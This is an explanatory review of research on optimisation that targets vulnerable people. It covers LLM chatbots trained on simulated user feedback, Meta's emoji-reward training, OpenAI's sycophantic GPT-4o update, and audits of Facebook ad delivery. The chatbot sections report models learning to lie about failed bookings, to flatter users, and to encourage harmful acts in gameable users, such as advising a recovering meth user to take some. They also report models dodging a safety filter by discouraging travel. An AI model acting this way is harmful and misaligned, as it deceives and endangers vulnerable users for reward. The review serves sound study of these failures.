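The most direct demonstration of discovery comes from a chatbot. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model, a system that generates text, to win approval from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Each round of training had four steps:

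1. The chatbot talks with many simulated users.
2. A second language model takes the user's point of view and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. An algorithm makes the chatbot more likely to write replies like the first group and less likely to write replies like the second, and the next round begins.

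Nobody wrote harmful replies for the chatbot to copy. It could find them only through random variation in what it wrote. Williams and colleagues tried this in four environments:

- In *therapy-talk*, users describe a temptation and want support for giving in to it. The twelve topics include gambling, eating, drinking and overspending.
- In *booking-assistance*, the chatbot tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see the error.
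- In *action-advice*, users ask whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking or online bingo. Those who go ahead have a good experience and give higher ratings afterwards.
- In *political-questions*, users ask about contested topics in a way that reveals their own views.

At first, every user was *gameable*, meaning they rewarded harmful responses. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds in all four environments. The chatbot claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful actions, and agreed with extreme political views. In therapy-talk, it told a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards that selling medicine from her workplace to buy more cards was a "temporary loan". Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. Most of these conversations lasted one or two turns, so the chatbot did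 not need to plan far ahead.

Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy-talk simulation so that most users were ordinary people who reward good advice. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, written like notes from earlier sessions. Profiles of gameable users included a trait suggesting they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other profiles suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users fell.

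In a version where 10% of users were gameable, the researchers compared replies to the same simulated user with different traits. A restaurant owner who had stopped using methamphetamine three days earlier wrote that he was exhausted and thinking of taking some to get through his shifts. The chatbot told him to take a small amount when his profile described him as overly dependent on it, but suggested exercise or meditation when his profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

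This shows that the discovery claim holds within the simulation. The chatbot was never given the same starting situation twice, so it had to learn which signals identified gameable users in general rather than repeat what a particular user had rewarded before. The exploitation claim holds only partly. Gameable users did raise the reward, but the researchers designed them to do so, and no real person ended up worse off.

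### Finding gameable users without the word "gullible"

The profiles made the task easy, since a model trained on much of the internet already associates being gullible with being easy to persuade. Williams and colleagues therefore tested other cues, using equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users.

Williams and colleagues first removed the profiles and left only the user's message. When the messages still made it fairly clear which users were gameable, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. They suggest that a label such as "gullible" may have made the model more careful. When the difference was hard to see, the chatbot had difficulty distinguishing the two groups after one message but not after two. They then gave both groups identical opening messages, so only the rest of the conversation could reveal who was gameable. The chatbot acted harmfully in 75% of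 conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

In another version, the profiles differed only in the users' favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, again faster than with the original profiles. Liking red has no natural connection to vulnerability, so this shows that a proxy for vulnerability can be arbitrary as long as it predicts the reward.

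A weak proxy may not be enough when vulnerable people are rare. Suppose that 75% of gameable users and 20% of other users show some cue. If half of all users are gameable, someone with the cue has a 79% chance of being gameable. If only 2% are, the chance is 7%, and a harmful reply to someone with the cue raises the expected reward only if a gameable user rewards it about thirteen times as strongly as an ordinary user punishes it. The 2% experiment used explicit character traits, and the tests with subtler cues used a population that was half gameable. Williams and colleagues did not report a test that combined subtle cues with a 2% share, which would be closest to a real platform.

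### Why standard tests missed the behaviour

Williams and colleagues used published tests to check the trained chatbots for *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or good advice, and for toxic language. One sycophancy test checks whether the chatbot changes its answer to a quiz question when the user adds an opinion. In another, the user asks for feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution and says they like or dislike it. In the toxicity test, the chatbot completes unfinished sentences.

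Test scores often stayed about the same even when every training user had been gameable, and they did not differ from the original model's when only 2% had been. The tests included no users who depended on the chatbot and wanted permission to drink, so they never triggered the harmful behaviour, and an average over ordinary prompts hides what happens to a small group. The behaviour also spread beyond the exact situations used in training. For example, a chatbot trained on action-advice consistently lied about bookings too.

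Other language models could recognize the harmful replies in the therapy-talk and political-questions environments when the researchers gave them conversations like those used in training. They were worse at recognizing the subtler behaviour in the other two. This kind of check requires access to the training situations, which usually only the company has.

Williams and colleagues also had the chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. In these notes, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it sometimes gave the user's dependence as a reason for the advice. The researchers caution that such notes may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so the apparent intent may not be real.

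### What the mitigations changed

The first remedy was to add safety examples from two public collections of good and bad replies to the training data. In therapy-talk this made little difference, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. The chatbot did score as less harmful on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a company that relied on those tests could have concluded that it had solved the problem.

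A later study suggests that this result may depend on the setting. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused therapy, advice and political environments with gameable users. It reports that safety training can increase or decrease harm, depending on how the environment is designed.

Williams and colleagues also tried using another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before the chatbot was trained on them. They tested four versions: a general instruction to look for harm, a longer list of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best.

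In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. In booking-assistance, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned instead to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge had full access to the failed booking and was explicitly told that hiding errors was deceptive, but it still let many of these replies through. This subtler behaviour may be worse in practice, because users would soon discover a missing ticket but may never suspect that the advice not to travel was an excuse.

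### Would a recommender do the same?

Unlike a chatbot, which writes its output, a recommender can only choose among existing items, so it cannot compose an argument for why a particular person should gamble tonight. But a large platform may already carry casino ads, fasting videos and get-rich schemes, and the recommender may only have to match them with the people susceptible to them. The chatbot also started with safety training that worked against harmful replies. A ranking model that predicts clicks has no comparable safeguard unless the company adds a rule.

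Williams and colleagues also put their cues in text, which language models read well, while a recommender has to find cues in clicks, pauses and purchases. These may be weaker, or may not exist for a given condition. The favourite-colour test shows that a learner can use a cue without understanding it, but the cue there was perfectly reliable. Platforms do have far more data. On a service with 100 million users, 2% is two million people, which could be enough to detect a faint pattern.

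The reward could be easier to exploit on a feed, because people can spend time viewing something without approving of it, while a thumbs up requires at least momentary approval of a reply. The training loop applies to feeds more directly than the reward does, since platforms already retrain recommenders on users' reactions.

The largest gap is that the users were simulated. El and Zou (2025) argue in *Moloch's Bargain* that language models now imitate people well enough that results on language tasks could transfer from simulation to reality. Even if this is true of typical users, it may not be true of people in a crisis, whose behaviour is harder to record and imitate. Williams and colleagues concede that some of their set-up is unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real users reward harmful replies.

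There is some evidence for such a minority. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as those in which the chatbot confirms a persecution story. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, and signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. This makes it a good deal more plausible that gameable users exist, but it doesn't establish that vulnerable people reward harmful replies more than others do, because people who rate conversations may not be typical and the study compared kinds of conversation rather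 than kinds of user.

### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has trained a chatbot on reactions from real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a model that predicts whether a reply will receive a heart emoji, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They trained three versions of the chatbot for helpfulness and safety, giving the heart prediction no weight, moderate weight or high weight, then randomly assigned users to them. Heart reactions rose by 9.7% with moderate weight and by 28% with high weight.

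The chatbot became more cheerful and learned to say goodbye more often, because users often leave a heart when they say goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the high-weight version. It sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished talking. The increase in hearts was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues also found that the prediction sometimes penalized justified refusals and tended to conflict with safety. Training on real reactions can therefore produce behaviour that increases the reward without helping the user. However, needless goodbyes are hardly exploitation, and the study did not compare vulnerable users with others.

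OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

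The failure in testing resembles the one in the simulations. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. OpenAI describes a change that affected users in general and gives no evidence that the model singled out vulnerable people. It found that stored memories of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, much as the profiles guided the chatbot in therapy-talk, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

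## Advertising experiments that hold the advertiser's targeting fixed

Researchers can buy ads to observe part of how a commercial platform treats real people, which simulations cannot show. Facebook lets anyone buy an ad, then reports how many men and women saw it, how old they were and where they live. Several research teams have used these reports to separate the platform's effect on who sees an ad from the advertiser's.

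### The paired-ad design

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, list four things that can make an ad's audience lopsided:

- the advertiser's choice of audience
- the platform's delivery algorithm
- the advertiser's objective, such as clicks or the widest possible reach
- outside conditions, such as more men being online that day, or rival advertisers bidding more for women

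The paired-ad design isolates the effect of the delivery algorithm. Researchers run two ads at the same time, with the same target audience, budget and objective, and change only the content, so both ads compete against the same other ads for the same people. If 60% of the eligible people online that day are men, both ads should reach about 60% men. Researchers therefore look for a difference between the two ads' audiences, rather than a departure from an even split.

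A standard test checks whether chance could explain that difference:

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of men in the two audiences, p is the share in both combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people reached. Suppose each ad reaches 1,500 people, and 50% of one audience and 45% of the other are men. Z is then 2.7, well above 1.96, a level it would exceed by chance alone about one time in twenty. With only 300 people per ad, the same gap gives a Z of 1.2, which could easily occur by chance.

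Race is harder to measure because Facebook does not report it. Ali and colleagues used North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's race. They uploaded lists of white voters from one group of regions and Black voters from another, so they could tell a viewer's race from the location in Facebook's report. They also ran housing ads with the regions swapped, to rule out geography as the cause. About 10% of deliveries fell outside the chosen regions, and the researchers could not assign a race to those viewers.

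### Budgets, invisible pictures and job ads

Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. Their first test varied only the daily budget, from $1 to $50. The ad's audience was more than 55% men at very low budgets and less than 45% men at high budgets. The likely reason is that other advertisers bid more for women, so a low-budget ad loses more of those auctions. Competition between advertisers can therefore skew an audience even when the platform does not predict who will like the ad. The researchers used equal budgets in all their later comparisons.

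The researchers then compared an ad for bodybuilding with one for cosmetics, both open to adults of any gender. The bodybuilding ad's audience was more than 75% men, and the cosmetics ad's was more than 90% women. To find out which part of the ads caused the difference, the researchers reduced both to a link and a blank picture. The audiences were then 48% and 40% men, respectively. Adding the text and headline changed little, but adding the picture restored the full gender skew. In another run, they swapped the two ads' pictures after six and a half hours. The skews reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

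Such a quick reversal suggested that software was analyzing the pictures. To test this, Ali and colleagues made five stereotypically masculine and five stereotypically feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but the file still contained the image data. When the ads were open to all adults in the United States, the audience was about 60% men for the "masculine" pictures and about 45% men for the "feminine" ones, whether the pictures were visible or transparent. Viewers' reactions do not explain the gap between the transparent ads, because viewers could not see any difference between them. This is the clearest evidence in the study that the platform's own classification of an ad can determine who sees it.

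The effect also appeared in ads for real opportunities. The researchers advertised 11 kinds of job, using five pictures for each, to a single audience:

- Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white.
- Ads for janitors reached over 65% women and over 75% Black users.
- In the most extreme cases, ads for supermarket cashiers reached 85% women and ads for taxi drivers reached 75% Black users.

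The share of Black users in the audience for housing ads ranged from 51% to over 72%, depending on the property. The audience for a neutral ad that linked to Google had about the same share of Black users as the highest of these, so a 72% share would mean little without a second ad to compare it with.

Ali and colleagues could draw conclusions only about the ads they ran, not about all ads for lumberjack jobs. They also did not claim that every skew is wrong. The audience was 80% white for an ad for country albums and 13% white for one for hip-hop albums, which may reflect users' musical tastes. Facebook could similarly defend the skew in the job ads by arguing that the algorithm had found the people best suited to each job.

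### Jobs with the same requirements

Imana and colleagues tested that defence in a 2021 study. They paired ads for jobs that required similar qualifications but were at employers, or in industries, with different shares of women. If delivery depended only on qualifications, both ads in a pair should reach the same mix of men and women. They repeated each comparison with three audiences on both Facebook and LinkedIn.

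| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women | Facebook runs with a significant skew | LinkedIn runs with a significant skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (about 14% of technical staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (18% across car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (62% across jewellery stores) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3, in the opposite direction |

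On Facebook, the ad for the employer with more women always reached a higher share of women. A difference in qualifications cannot easily explain why more women saw an ad to deliver groceries than an ad to deliver pizza. The algorithm may instead have learned from data that reflected who already worked at each company. Women may also have been more likely to click on Instacart's grocery ad, in which case the platform's prediction of clicks would have been accurate, but the platform would still have caused the skew.

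The LinkedIn result is weaker evidence than the table suggests. LinkedIn does not report viewers' gender, so the researchers inferred it from location, and they could not infer it for 31% to 44% of impressions in the runs for which they gave a breakdown. In one of the driver comparisons, women made up 49% of the identifiable impressions for Domino's and 54% for Instacart. The gap is in the expected direction, but with only 474 and 426 impressions, Z is just 1.6. The experiments make a very large skew on LinkedIn unlikely, but they could have missed a modest one.

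Imana and colleagues also tested whether the advertiser's objective caused the skew on Facebook. They had first asked Facebook for conversions, which meant finding people likely to act on the ad. When they asked for the widest possible reach instead, the skew shrank but was still significant in at least two of three runs for every job. Asking for conversions therefore probably added to the skew, but the platform produced some of it even when the advertiser had not asked for likely applicants.

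### For-profit colleges

Seeing a job ad rarely hurts anyone. A later study, *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024), used ads for American for-profit colleges, which could more plausibly cause harm. Research cited in the paper found that students at these colleges default on loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere. Black students make up 25% of enrolment at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones.

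The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones. All six offered online degrees, and most admitted the large majority of applicants. Each audience contained 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters from North Carolina. The first ads were kept plain, with the same wording and a picture of a campus or logo. In all six runs, the for-profit college's ad reached a higher share of Black users than the public college's, and the difference was significant in five.

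The researchers then used ads the colleges had run. The for-profit colleges more often pictured Black students and the public ones white students, and the researchers chose ads that reflected this. The skew grew for every pair of colleges. In one comparison between Strayer University and Colorado State University, it rose from 7 percentage points with the plain ads to 11 with the colleges' own.

Finally, they advertised three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment: DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser. Each university's ad reached relatively more Black users than the ad for its public counterpart, and the difference was significant for two of the three. In one run, the audience for DeVry's ad was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's.

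The platform caused these gaps, in the sense that the researchers had given it balanced audiences and identical instructions. But it may have learned the pattern from earlier advertisers. Imana and colleagues expected the skew because for-profit colleges have long aimed their recruitment at Black Americans, and Meta's algorithm uses the past behaviour of similar users. If casinos spent years targeting heavy gamblers, they could leave a similar record, and a new casino using default targeting could benefit from it without knowing.

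The study did not follow the people who saw the ads, so it cannot show whether more Black users enrolled, took on debt or regretted enrolling. Race is also not a vulnerability in itself, although a group with less money or less access to good advice may have more to lose from a poor college.

### A political leaning the advertiser did not select

Facebook users usually state their gender in their profile, but the platform often has to infer their politics. In *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2021), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues spent more than $13,000 testing whether ad delivery also varies with users' politics.

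In one experiment, they adapted the voter-record method to party membership. They uploaded equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, as far as they could match them, and did not select any of Facebook's political categories. An ad for Bernie Sanders reached an audience that was almost 70% Democrats, while an ad for Donald Trump reached one that was less than 40% Democrats. The skew disappeared when they used lists of political donors instead of voters, perhaps because Facebook had too little data about those people. A platform's ability to act on a trait the advertiser did not specify may therefore depend on how much data it has about each person.

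Another experiment used two ads that looked identical to users, each with an American flag and a call to register to vote. Both ads took users to a government website, but the researchers' server gave Facebook's crawler, the program that inspects links, a Trump campaign page for one ad and a Sanders page for the other. The Sanders version still reached relatively more liberals. Reaching the same number of conservatives cost 1.4 times as much with the Sanders page as with the Trump page, and the reverse held for liberals. Because the researchers had picked the liberal and conservative audiences from Facebook's own categories, this test shows that the platform classifies the ad. The voter-record test is better evidence that the platform acts on a trait nobody selected.

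The price difference grew in a week-long test with ordinary campaign ads. Reaching 1,000 people in a liberal audience cost $21 for the Sanders ad and more than $40 for the Trump ad, although both ads were set to optimize for reach rather than clicks. In documentation that Ali and colleagues quoted in 2019, Facebook told advertisers that "the higher an ad's relevance score, the less it will cost". If the same rule applied to gambling, a casino could pay less to reach compulsive gamblers, the people it is most likely to harm, than an advertiser whose product the system rated a poor match for them.

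### Faces, and who responds to them

The skews described so far could all come from a simple rule that matches each ad with its stereotypical audience. In *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022) found a pattern that fits this rule less well. They bought 100 stock photos of people who varied in age, gender and race, and ran the same ad for a careers guide with each photo.

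Delivery often skewed toward users who resembled the people pictured. On average, the audience was 74% Black for ads that pictured Black people and 56% Black for ads that pictured white people. But ads that pictured teenage girls and young women did not mainly reach women. The ads with teenage girls reached an adult audience that was 57% male, and men over 55 received a disproportionate share of the ads that pictured younger women.

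Clothing, lighting or facial expression might have caused these differences, so the researchers used an image generator to make artificial faces and varied the age, gender or race of the same "person" while keeping the rest of the picture as constant as they could. Most of the pattern remained. Black users made up 81% of the audience for ads showing artificial Black adults and 50% for ads showing artificial white adults. In a test with job ads, white users made up 56% of the audience for one ad and 29% for another that differed only in the person pictured.

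The tendency to show ads with pictures of young women to older men is closer to the concern about vulnerability, because it is what we would expect if the system had learned who responds to such pictures. Kaplan and colleagues mention press reports of a similar result, in which Facebook showed US ads for the video app Musical.ly (now TikTok) that pictured young women mostly to middle-aged men. They also cite a report that scammers rely on ad delivery to find the people most likely to fall for their scams. That would be a clear case of emergent targeting, but the report is a journalistic account, and the experiments did not test its claim.

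In *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising*, Sehgal and Svirsky (2024) tried to separate the platform's choices from its users' tastes. They advertised wedding photographers on Instagram to adults interested in wedding photography, using 12 pictures of couples and a closely cropped version of each. Women made up 82% of the people who saw the full pictures but only 46% of those who saw the cropped versions, although the targeting was the same. When the pictures were cropped, 31% of viewers liked those of people with lighter skin and 24% liked those of people with darker skin.

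The platform might have caused that gap in likes by showing each picture to different viewers, but when Sehgal and Svirsky adjusted for the viewers' age and gender, the estimated penalty for darker skin fell only from 6.4 to 5.6 percentage points. Users' own preferences may explain most of the penalty, or the platform may have selected viewers by traits that the researchers could not see. Meta's tool for dividing a budget between ads then spent about 64% of the money on the pictures with lighter skin. Favoring ads that got more likes would be enough to enlarge the disparity, even if the tool did not otherwise favor lighter skin.

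In an extra experiment from the same project, the researchers ran 1,200 ads at once, and Meta warned them that it could not optimize so many. Twelve percent of viewers liked an ad, compared with 22% in the main experiment. This suggests that choosing the audience can have a large effect on response, although the comparison was unplanned and the two experiments differed in other ways.

### What Meta says about delivery skew

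In 2019, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sued Facebook over housing ads. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery system created discrimination. In another case, it argued that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". The paired-ad experiments contradict the second claim, because advertisers who made identical choices reached different people.

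In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) studied 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared two or more versions of a campaign. They call the tendency of different ads to reach different audiences "divergent delivery" and describe it as normal and intentional. An advertiser who tests two ads usually wants to know how each would perform in practice, including with the audience the platform would find for it. Four of the paper's five authors worked for Meta, one of them part-time.

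This is a reasonable account of what most advertisers want, but it defends the practice and accepts the main finding of the outside experiments.

Burtch and colleagues also measured much more than outsiders can. They compared audiences on age, gender and other basic facts, and on the 72 numbers in an embedding that Meta uses to rank ads. They counted a difference as meaningful if it exceeded 0.2 standard deviations of that trait among users. Across all the tests, 22% of the differences passed this threshold. That figure overstates how much the algorithm contributed, because many advertisers had given their campaigns different audiences or budgets.

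The researchers therefore narrowed the sample to 46,912 tests with the same goal, audience, budget and bidding. When advertisers asked for conversions, 14.4% of the differences still passed the threshold. When they asked only for awareness, which tells the platform to show the ad widely, 5.1% did. Audiences diverge more when the advertiser relies more on the platform to predict a response. The casino in the earlier auction example was paying for deposits, which are conversions, so it belongs to the group with the larger differences.

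Some of the imbalance was in the embedding, so the platform was sorting people by learned patterns as well as by age and gender. Outside researchers had not been able to observe this before. Burtch and colleagues do not report what any of the 72 numbers in the embedding represents, and the result does not show whether any of them tracks compulsion, illness or debt.

Advertisers can avoid much of the effect through their choice of campaign settings. Burtch and colleagues found 20 tests in which both arms had identical settings, used awareness as the objective, and showed a single still image to each person about once. They detected no overall imbalance across these tests, although there were few of them. In 2021, Imana and colleagues found a skew even with reach as the objective, but they did not limit how often each person saw the ad. Outside Meta, *Into the Unknown* (2026) applies a related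 design to Google, comparing campaigns that differ only in whether they maximize clicks or conversions.

### The distance from gender and politics to vulnerability

These experiments are strong evidence that Facebook's delivery creates gaps between audiences, because different teams, using different products, found gaps when the advertiser's choices were the same. The invisible pictures and the identical voting ads show that users' reactions to the ad cannot be the whole cause. All of the gaps, however, concern gender, age, race or politics, and a gambling problem may be harder to detect from the data.

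Competition also limits how well the results generalize. Both ads in a pair face the same rivals, so rivals alone cannot create the gap, but they can change its size. If many casinos bid for the same heavy gamblers, those people become expensive to reach, and a casino with a small budget may reach fewer of them than it would if the algorithm's predictions alone decided who saw the ad. A skew measured in one week with a $50 budget may be larger or smaller for an advertiser who spends a thousand times as much.

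The experiments provide much less support for the discovery claim, because an advertiser cannot see what viewers had clicked on before. The hip-hop ad may have reached Black users because the system inferred something new about them, or because many of them already followed hip-hop artists.

These experiments provide almost no evidence about exploitation, because the researchers did not measure whether anyone was worse off afterwards. Harm was also unlikely, because most teams took care to advertise only real jobs, homes, courses and similar things.

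None of these experiments advertised gambling, loans or diets. A paired test could compare a casino ad with a shoe ad, but Facebook would still report only age, gender and location. To learn whether problem gamblers saw more of the casino ad, researchers would need a list of known problem gamblers instead of the public voter records. They would then have to upload those people's names to an advertising platform and pay it to show some of them the casino ad.

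## Who receives scam, weight-loss and gambling ads

Researchers can study who sees harmful ads without buying any by asking volunteers to record the ads that real companies and scammers show them. This method captures ads that can hurt people, but budgets and audiences differ from ad to ad, so the causes of any gap between groups are harder to separate than in a paired-ad experiment.

### What 132 Facebook users saw

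Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023), in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, studied the ads shown to a panel of Facebook users in the United States. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the ads in their desktop news feed, along with Facebook's explanation of how the advertiser had chosen its audience. Each person took part for three months between November 2021 and September 2022. The researchers recruited 184 people and analyzed data from the 132 who contributed at least 30 ads.

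The recruits saw 88,509 different ads. The researchers and two trained assistants sorted a random sample of 32,587 by hand. When they suspected a scam, they visited the advertised website and read reviews of the company. Five of their categories matter here:

- *Deceptive* ads (1.8% of the total) include likely scams, false claims and predatory offers, such as a guaranteed monthly income.
- *Clickbait* (3.9%) withholds information or uses sensational headlines to get a click.
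- *Potentially prohibited* ads (0.8%) promote things that Facebook's rules appear to ban, such as tobacco and unsafe dietary supplements.
- *Sensitive financial* ads (4.8%) offer products such as loans, credit cards and mortgages.
- *Other sensitive* ads (2.1%) include those for gambling, weight loss and alcohol.

In monthly surveys, participants disliked 44% to 50% of the ads from these five categories, compared with 29% of ads for everyday products and events. Ali and colleagues therefore call the five categories "problematic". The financial category includes both high-interest loans and ordinary savings accounts, so the label covers very different kinds of ads.

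Problematic ads made up 12% of the ads the average participant saw. The median was 10%, but for some people the share was more than three times that. Deceptive ads were the most concentrated, with 36 people receiving 80% of all showings.

Some of this concentration would occur without steering. A few people use Facebook far more than others, and even for everyday ads, 60 of the 132 participants accounted for 80% of impressions. Rare ads also tend to look unevenly spread by chance, and the sample contained only 542 deceptive ads, about four per person. But potentially prohibited ads were less than half as common as deceptive ads yet slightly less concentrated, so heavy use and rarity probably don't explain all of it.

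The share of ads that were problematic was 5.1 percentage points higher for participants born before 1980 than for younger participants. It was 6.4 points lower for women than for other participants, mainly because women saw fewer financial ads. If age is a rough stand-in for vulnerability, more vulnerable people in this panel did see a larger share of problematic ads. Advertisers caused part of the age gap, because those running deceptive and clickbait ads included older users in their audiences more often than advertisers of everyday products did.

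### Ads that anyone could have received

About a fifth of the ads in the sample used default targeting, which left them open to all 267 million adult Facebook users in the country. Ali and colleagues looked at these ads separately to estimate the platform's role. If older people still get more of the problematic ones, the advertiser's choice of audience cannot be the reason.

In the table, the baseline is the share of problematic ads among the default-targeted ads seen by younger, white, non-Hispanic men without a degree. The other columns give the difference in percentage points associated with each trait, holding the other traits constant. A dagger marks a statistically significant difference.

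| Category | Baseline share | Older | Women | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All problematic ads | 19.1% | +7.7† | −5.9† | +1.0 | +1.7 |
| Deceptive | 1.4% | +1.1 | −0.7 | +0.7 | +2.8† |
| Clickbait | 2.3% | +4.1† | −0.3 | +1.1 | −2.1 |
| Potentially prohibited | 1.3% | −0.3 | −0.6† | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| Sensitive financial | 13.3% | +3.4 | −4.6† | −0.7 | +2.7 |
| Other sensitive (gambling, weight loss, alcohol) | 0.9% | −0.5 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

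The gap for older people remained, at 7.7 points, and was if anything larger than among all ads. Clickbait and financial ads made up most of it. Deceptive ads contributed only about one point, and that difference was not significant on its own. The result is therefore better evidence that Facebook's delivery steers clickbait to older people than that it steers scams to them.

Scams went disproportionately to Hispanic participants, whose share of deceptive ads was 2.8 points higher, about three times the baseline. Only 16 active participants were Hispanic, so a few people with unusual feeds could have produced much of this difference. The study also ran 36 tests, pairing six traits with six outcomes, and about two would be significant by chance alone. It found six significant results, which suggests that some of the gaps are real but doesn't show which ones.

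Ali and colleagues attribute these gaps to the platform's optimization. They are probably right in part, but competition among advertisers could also contribute. If many advertisers of everyday products bid for people in their thirties, older people will see fewer of those ads, and other ads will make up a larger share of what they see. Unlike the paired-ad experiments, a panel study cannot rule out competition as the sole cause of the gaps it finds. The researchers also could not see how much each advertiser had spent.

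Black participants saw 1.3 points more clickbait across all ads and 1.1 points more among default-targeted ads. The second gap was not statistically significant, and Ali and colleagues conclude that the disparity appears only when advertisers choose the audience. That conclusion needs more caution, because the estimate barely changed and was less precise because it was based on fewer ads. We cannot tell from these data whether the platform contributed.

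### The missing skew in gambling and weight-loss ads

Ads in the category most relevant to compulsive gambling and eating disorders showed no significant demographic skew under default targeting. This is evidence against the simple explanation that Facebook sends such ads to one age group or gender whenever an advertiser's settings allow it.

However, the test was weak. The sample contained 631 ads in this category. If a fifth of them used default targeting, as a fifth of all ads did, the test had only about 130 ads, or one per participant. The estimate for women was 0.4 points above a baseline of 0.9%, and the upper end of its margin of error was about one point above the baseline, so the data are compatible with women seeing twice as many of these ads as men.

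These advertisers also relied less on default targeting. Their median audience was about 50 million people, compared with 118 million for everyday products. Only 2.9% of the ads in this category targeted Facebook's "gambling" interest, and three quarters targeted no interests. As many as a quarter used lookalike audiences, which Facebook builds from an advertiser's own list.

The null result is less reassuring because the analysis covered only default-targeted ads, which leaves out lookalike audiences. With a lookalike audience, a casino uploads its customer list, and the platform works out what those customers have in common and finds other people like them. If Facebook had learned to recognize compulsive gamblers, the effect would probably appear in these audiences. Ali and colleagues suggest that advertisers of sensitive products often rely on the platform to find vulnerable people in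 this way. Their data measure how often advertisers used the tool, but not whether the people it found were vulnerable.

Ali and colleagues recorded the panel's age, gender, race and education, but none of these is itself a vulnerability like a gambling addiction or a history of being scammed. Earlier research suggests that older people may be more susceptible to clickbait, but age does not distinguish a healthy retired accountant from a widower who has already lost money to two scams. Ali and colleagues write that they did not examine how gambling ads are distributed among people with gambling addictions. They also collected the ads people saw but not their click histories, so the study cannot show whether Facebook had inferred something new about the 36 people who got most of the deceptive ads or was showing them more of what they had clicked on before.

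### Scam ads follow the people who click on them

According to internal Meta documents that Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on in November 2025, users who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's ad system tries to match ads to a person's interests. This could concentrate scam ads on a few people. The story is reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

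In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal online casinos and banned medical products. According to another document, Meta's platforms showed users an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. Meta banned advertisers only if its software calculated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud.

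Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and said Meta had later reached a lower figure, which he declined to give. He added that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. Stone disputed how much scam advertising Meta carries, but in the story Meta did not contest the statement that clicking on a scam ad leads to more of them.

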